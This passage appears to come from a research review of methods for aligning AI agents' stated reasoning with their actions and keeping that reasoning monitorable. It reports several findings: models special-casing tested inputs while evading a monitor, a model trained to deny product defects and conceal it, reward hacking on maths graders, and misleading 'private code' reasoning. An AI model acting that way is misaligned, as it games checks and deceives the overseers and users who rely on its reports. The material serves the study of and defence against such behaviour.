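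1. A program searches the last four sentences of the agent's reasoning for one explicit next action, such as a tap at stated coordinates or a swipe in a stated direction. It selects the attempt only if this plan matches the annotated action and the agent then did something else, which was wrong.
2. In a selected attempt, the plan's tokens get an advantage of max(A, 0) instead of A. If A is −0.58, the wrong action still gets −0.58, but the plan gets 0.
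3. PACT keeps the agent's reasoning word for word, puts the annotated action after it, and trains the model to prefer that ending to the one it chose.

The repair in step 3 adds the following term to the loss, which training minimises:

w · [ log p(wrong action | reasoning) − log p(correct action | reasoning) ]

The weight w increases with how much more the model favours the wrong action than a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning does. If the plan was wrong and the action right, the attempt gets only the ordinary reward, so PACT doesn't teach the agent to carry out bad plans.

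Cai and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can read screenshots, on the same 10,000 phone steps and tested each version on AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks. A program also checked whether each action matched the agent's reasoning on 8,444 recorded phone screens. They trained four desktop versions in the same way for OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks.

| Training | AndroidWorld success | OSWorld success | Actions matching the reasoning |
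|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 60.34% | 40.92% | 83.71% |
| With action repair, whatever the plan said | 61.21% | 41.19% | 80.04% |
| With action repair only after a correct plan | 62.93% | 42.55% | 86.43% |
| PACT (repair after a correct plan, plus plan protection) | 68.97% | 44.17% | 89.74% |

The version that repaired actions regardless of the plan is the most informative control. It completed one more phone task than ordinary GRPO, but its actions matched its reasoning less often. When the recorded screens came with an instruction for each step, the match fell further, from 86.39% to 78.47%. This version probably learned to disregard its reasoning because it was also trained on correct actions that followed reasoning for different ones. Training can therefore improve an agent's actions while making them match its reasoning less closely. Dong and colleagues suspected a similar effect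 in AgentCPM-GUI, but they had no matched version of the model to compare it with.

PACT's own gain in consistency is smaller than it looks because the percentages leave out steps where the program couldn't find an intended action in the response. PACT had 592 such steps and ordinary GRPO had 226. Contradictions between reasoning and action fell from 1,339 to 806, but clear matches rose by only 167. The rest of the drop reflects an increase in steps with no readable plan. As a share of all 8,444 steps, matches rose from 81.5% to 83.4%, but with step instructions they fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.7%. The program also relies on surface keywords, so it can misread a mention of an app's "Home" tab as a plan to press the phone's home button.

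The gain in success is ten more phone tasks out of 116, which chance could partly explain. But the desktop versions ranked in the same order, which makes a real effect more likely. Most of the gain on phones came from protecting the plan. On the recorded screens, the model without protection got 720 actions wrong that ordinary GRPO had got right, compared with 553 for PACT. Penalising a correct plan apparently damages skills the model already had.

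To test execution separately from planning, Cai and colleagues took 23 screens on which the GRPO model had stated a valid plan and then wrongly opened an app. They gave every version of the model the same reasoning and asked only for the action. PACT chose correctly on all 23. The GRPO model chose correctly on 13 when it tried again, which means it didn't make many of its original errors consistently. The version that repaired actions regardless of the plan chose correctly on 22, so we can't tell from this test why PACT did better on whole tasks.

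### Scoring actions against the evidence

An agent's words can imply an action without naming one. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents write a belief line before each action, listing the answers they still thought possible. A line with several answers implies that the agent should keep looking. The untrained models often listed several answers and then gave one anyway, although they were instructed to wait until the evidence settled the question.

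In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift a cup or give its answer. It has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which hid nothing. The red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. The table shows four possible next turns.

| Belief line | Action | Outcome reward | Reward from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | Depends on the final answer | 0.00 |
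| All cups | Lift cup 2 | Depends on the final answer | 0.00 |
| Cups 2 and 4 | Answer "cup 4" | 1 or 0 | −7.42 |
| Cup 4 | Answer "cup 4" | 1 or 0 | −7.42 |

Under an outcome reward, a lucky guess gets as much reward as an answer the agent has checked. In this set-up it gets slightly more, because the reward shrinks a little with each step. Looking first still gets more reward on average, but in any one episode training may reinforce a guess or penalize a careful search.

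Sin and colleagues replace this with Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs. The simulator knows the rules of the task, so after each step it can compute the exact probability of every possible answer from what the agent has seen. A teacher program uses these probabilities to look ahead and value each possible action. Here lifting a cup is worth much more than guessing, since one more lift reveals where the cylinder is. The trainer samples several turns from the same point in an episode, scores each one by how strongly the teacher favours its action, and reinforces those that score better than the others. Answering "cup 4" scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there.

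This reward doesn't depend on the belief line, as the identical scores in the table show. The update still makes the whole turn, including that line, more or less likely.

Sin and colleagues trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven kinds of game, then tested them on new games of the same kinds, visual puzzles and simulated kitchen tasks. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own line still listed several answers, the untrained models, writing the same kind of line, gave an answer 3–68% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The trained models did so 0.1–2.2% of the time. Their training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points, while GRPO with an outcome reward lowered it by 1.0 point, partly because many groups of attempts contained no success and so gave the model nothing to learn from.

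The agents learned to act on a line that doesn't affect their reward because its content was correlated with the actions that training reinforced. When the evidence is insufficient, the line usually lists several answers. Training reinforces turns in which the agent keeps looking, and most of these turns contain such a line, so the two become linked. The same selection effect spread the name "Alice" in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment, but here the unrewarded text was useful. The effect probably depends on the model writing fairly accurate lines from the start. If most of its lines had been wrong, training with the same reward might have led it to ignore them.

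#### What happened when the reward did read the belief line

In a further test on a 4-billion-parameter model, Sin and colleagues rewarded only the accuracy of the line. On the familiar games, the model did about as well as before training (24.6% against 24.5%), and on the kitchen tasks it did much worse (19.7% against 34.0%).

Rewarding the line as well as the action made the line more accurate on the familiar games, where it listed exactly the right possibilities on 57% of turns, up from 39%. The agent also followed the line more closely, even when the line was wrong. On turns where the line named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, the agent answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the extra reward. The agent's accuracy stayed about the same on the familiar games and fell from 55.5% to 45.8% on the kitchen tasks. An agent that follows its words more closely can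 therefore perform worse if those words are unreliable.

Even when rewarded only for their actions, the agents did not read the evidence any better. Their belief lines were not consistently more accurate than before, and wrong answers despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%. The study shows that a better reward for actions can strengthen the tie between belief and action, but not whether the outcome reward weakens it, because the agents trained on that reward wrote no belief lines.

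#### Judging steps by foresight

Where no simulator can compute the evidence, a person or another model can judge in advance whether a step seems wise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a way to prevent cheating that takes several steps to set up. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits it only with

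immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval estimates how useful the step will be later and must not depend on what actually happened afterwards.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so it scored well on its own tests but badly on hidden ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. The other two experiments involved loan decisions and a small grid world.

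MONA would reward a stated plan according to the overseer's opinion of it instead of later test results. A plan would then no longer become more common merely because the agent followed it with an undisclosed shortcut that passed the tests. But an overseer who reads the plan is grading its wording, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent still has an incentive to make a step look good to the overseer. They also expect performance to drop somewhat, since the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems.

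### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that changes the model's answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reward a related property, which is how much the reasoning helps to predict the output. For each task x, the model writes n attempts, each with reasoning zᵢ and an output oᵢ such as a piece of code. The reward for attempt i is

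rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm measures how likely the model is to write this code after its own reasoning. The other measures how likely it is, on average, to write the same code after the reasoning from each attempt in the group. For example, if there are four attempts and the code has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the difference in brackets is ln(0.8 / 0.275) ≈ 1.07. If the code were equally likely after each attempt's reasoning, the difference would be zero. Real code has far smaller probabilities, but the difference depends only on their ratio.

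Vestigial reasoning therefore earns no reward. An agent also gains little by writing "I'll correct the calculation" before both genuine fixes and special cases, because the text doesn't help predict which will follow. No judge reads the reasoning, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

#### Preventing a private code

The formula rewards any reliable link between text and code, including a misleading one. An agent would get as much reward as an honest agent if it wrote "I'll correct the calculation" only before special-casing the input, and "I'll special-case the input" only before genuine fixes.

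To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model may change what it does after a given text. They compare it with a frozen copy from before this training, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (p_new − p_old)² / p_old

The sum runs over possible outputs, and the divergence must stay within a budget ε. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, and the old model special-cases the input 10% of the time after a certain text. Raising that to 29% would use up a budget of 0.4, and raising it to 50% would require a budget of about 1.8. The constraint therefore makes it hard to give old words a new meaning, but the model can still change which texts it writes.

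The limit keeps a plan's wording from taking on new meanings, but it also preserves misleading ones that the starting model already has. If that model special-cases the input after writing "I'll correct the calculation", the limit helps keep it doing so, and the model can improve mainly by writing something else.

#### Results on concealed shortcuts

Anwar and colleagues applied this to the Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. This further training did not reward passing tests or satisfying a monitor. The table shows results on 192 new Python problems with four attempts each. A shortcut is code that passes the visible tests but fails the full set. The figures after training are averages over several runs.

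| Model | Shortcuts | Correct solutions | Shortcuts the monitor flagged | Other solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the limit (ε = 0.4) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected shortcuts fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining shortcuts. Without the limit, the model cheated even less, but about 69% of its solutions failed the visible tests too, and the monitor raised many more false alarms.

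Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways such a model can improve. In revelation, the model takes the same shortcut but now describes it in its reasoning. In replacement, it writes different reasoning and then behaves differently, for example by solving the problem properly. The reward doesn't favour either. The outcome depends on which combinations of reasoning and code the starting model can already produce, and this model had been trained to avoid describing its shortcuts.

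To see which had happened, they swapped the reasoning between models. The old model solved 12.0% of the problems after its own reasoning and 47.6% after the new model's, close to the 48.2% that the new model solved after the same reasoning. Training had hardly changed what the model did after a given piece of reasoning, but it had taught the model to write reasoning that led to correct code, which is replacement. The higher detection rate among the remaining shortcuts suggests some revelation as well.

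Another experiment started with a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned from made-up documents to deny known product defects to customers and to conceal this in its reasoning. Training with the limit reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant attempts, with large differences between runs, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Training without the limit eliminated the denials, so the limit apparently kept the model closer to the dishonest version it started from.

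The effect was much weaker on models that hadn't learned to conceal anything. Anwar and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning contained at least one passage that changed the probability of its answer by more than ten percentage points. On hard science questions, training gpt-oss-120b with the reward raised this share from 41.9% to 45.5%, while the reasoning grew from about 71 sentences to 115. After compression training had shortened the model's reasoning, the same reward raised the share from 37.4% to 41.9%. Both increases were within the margin of error.

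#### Informative about what?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, had already shown why predictive reasoning may not be enough. Let Y be the property that a monitor cares about, such as whether the code cheats. The information that reasoning Z gives about output O then splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

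The left-hand part of the sum is what the reasoning reveals about cheating, and the other part is everything else it reveals about the code, such as which file and variable names the agent will use. Because training rewards a higher total, a plan that describes an edit to nanops.py in detail but leaves out the special case could earn a good reward.

#### A reward that does read the reasoning

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, take the opposite approach and have a model read the reasoning during training. They add to a prompt something that might sway the answer, such as a suggested answer, a new fact or a motive to deceive. One judgement is whether the answer matches the result the addition favours. Another, made without seeing the answer, is whether the reasoning openly names the addition as a reason for choosing that result.

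| | Reasoning admits the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the favoured result | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

Baker and colleagues' monitor lowered the reward for admitting misbehaviour, whereas this one raises it. But an agent gets 0 if it ignores a motive to deceive, and 4 if it deceives and says why. The highest reward therefore goes to taking a shortcut and openly announcing it, as with a bonus for following the plan.

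Fu and colleagues also tried two methods that don't use this reward. Both use a copy of the model with private instructions to explain the addition's role. In one, the copy writes examples for the model to imitate. In the other, it guides the model's own reasoning token by token. Monitorability rose by 0.01 to 30.5 points out of 100 in all 27 combinations of three training methods, three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters and three monitors.

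That score uses an upper bound on how well the monitor works, because some of the answers it flags would have been the same without the addition. For example, if the favoured answer appears 50% of the time with the addition and 40% without it, and the monitor flags a fifth of the favoured answers given with the addition, it might have caught every answer that the addition caused, or none. Fu and colleagues therefore also calculated a lower bound, which rose in 26 of the 27 combinations.

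One example from Fu and colleagues clearly shows a model breaking its plan. The prompt described an app that collects user data and a writer whose career would benefit from advertising it as private. Before training, the model reasoned that it had to refuse to deceive people, but its answer promoted the app's privacy. After each kind of training, its reasoning linked the answer to the pressure for downloads, but the answer still promoted the app's privacy. Fu and colleagues did not test models that were trying to conceal their reasons.

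### Requirements, and the agent that special-cases the input

These methods need different things from a developer:

| Method | What training needs | Main cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | A correct action for every step | About 2% more training time on phone tasks, plus the annotation | 9 billion parameters |
| Verifiable beliefs | A simulator with known rules | 74 GPU-hours, against 120 for a method that used a judge model | 4 to 8 billion |
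| MONA | An overseer who can judge steps in advance | Possible loss of performance | Gemini 1.5 Flash and small grid-world agents |
| Reward for predictive reasoning | A frozen copy of the model | Scoring each output after every reasoning text in its group | 7 to 120 billion |
| *Learning to Be Monitored* | Paired prompts and, for the reward, a judge model | Two judgements per attempt | 4 to 24 billion |

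None of the experiments involved a plan covering dozens of later steps. PACT's plans name only the next action, agents with belief lines rewrite those lines every turn, and the models in Anwar and colleagues' experiments answered directly after reasoning. To apply Anwar and colleagues' reward to an opening plan, a trainer could score each run's commands again with the plans from the other attempts. With eight attempts, that would take 64 scorings of long runs.

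PACT wouldn't stop an agent that says it will correct the calculation in nanops.py, then special-cases the tested input and passes the tests, because PACT targets wrong actions and this one gets full reward. Comparing the agent's edit with an annotated one would mark the special case as wrong, but then the ordinary reward would already penalise it. The comparison would also penalise valid fixes that differ from the annotated one.

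Verifiable beliefs would work if a simulator could calculate how likely the code is to be correct on untested inputs, but no simulator can do that exactly for an ordinary code repository. Hidden tests are a rough substitute, and they would reduce the reward for the shortcut regardless of the plan's wording. MONA would help if the agent weakened a test early to exploit it later. But special-casing an input takes a single edit, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent that kind of cheating. A plan-enforcing executor would also struggle, because special-casing the input looks like carrying out the step "edit the calculation".

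The reward for predictive reasoning has the best chance, because it gives little credit to a plan that the agent writes before both genuine fixes and special cases. But the reward weakens as the shortcut becomes routine. If half of an agent's attempts take the shortcut, its reasoning can provide at most one bit of information about whether a given attempt will. If 98% do, as at the end of the worked example, it can provide at most about 0.14 bits. A developer would therefore need to use this reward before the shortcut became a habit.

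If the predictive reward is used early, it has to be combined with the reward for passing tests. Like a bonus for following the plan, the combination would still favour an announced shortcut over an honest fix. Anwar and colleagues' earlier experiments added a monitor that penalised signs of cheating. One used maths problems whose grader accepted any negative number as correct. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with only the task and monitor rewards learned to write genuine-looking working and then give a negative answer. When the predictive reward was added, it cheated less and its reasoning was more open. In the worked example, too, the honest fix scored highest only with both a bonus and a penalty. But the monitor grades the reasoning, which creates pressure to conceal cheating, so the predictive reward has to be strong enough to outweigh that pressure.
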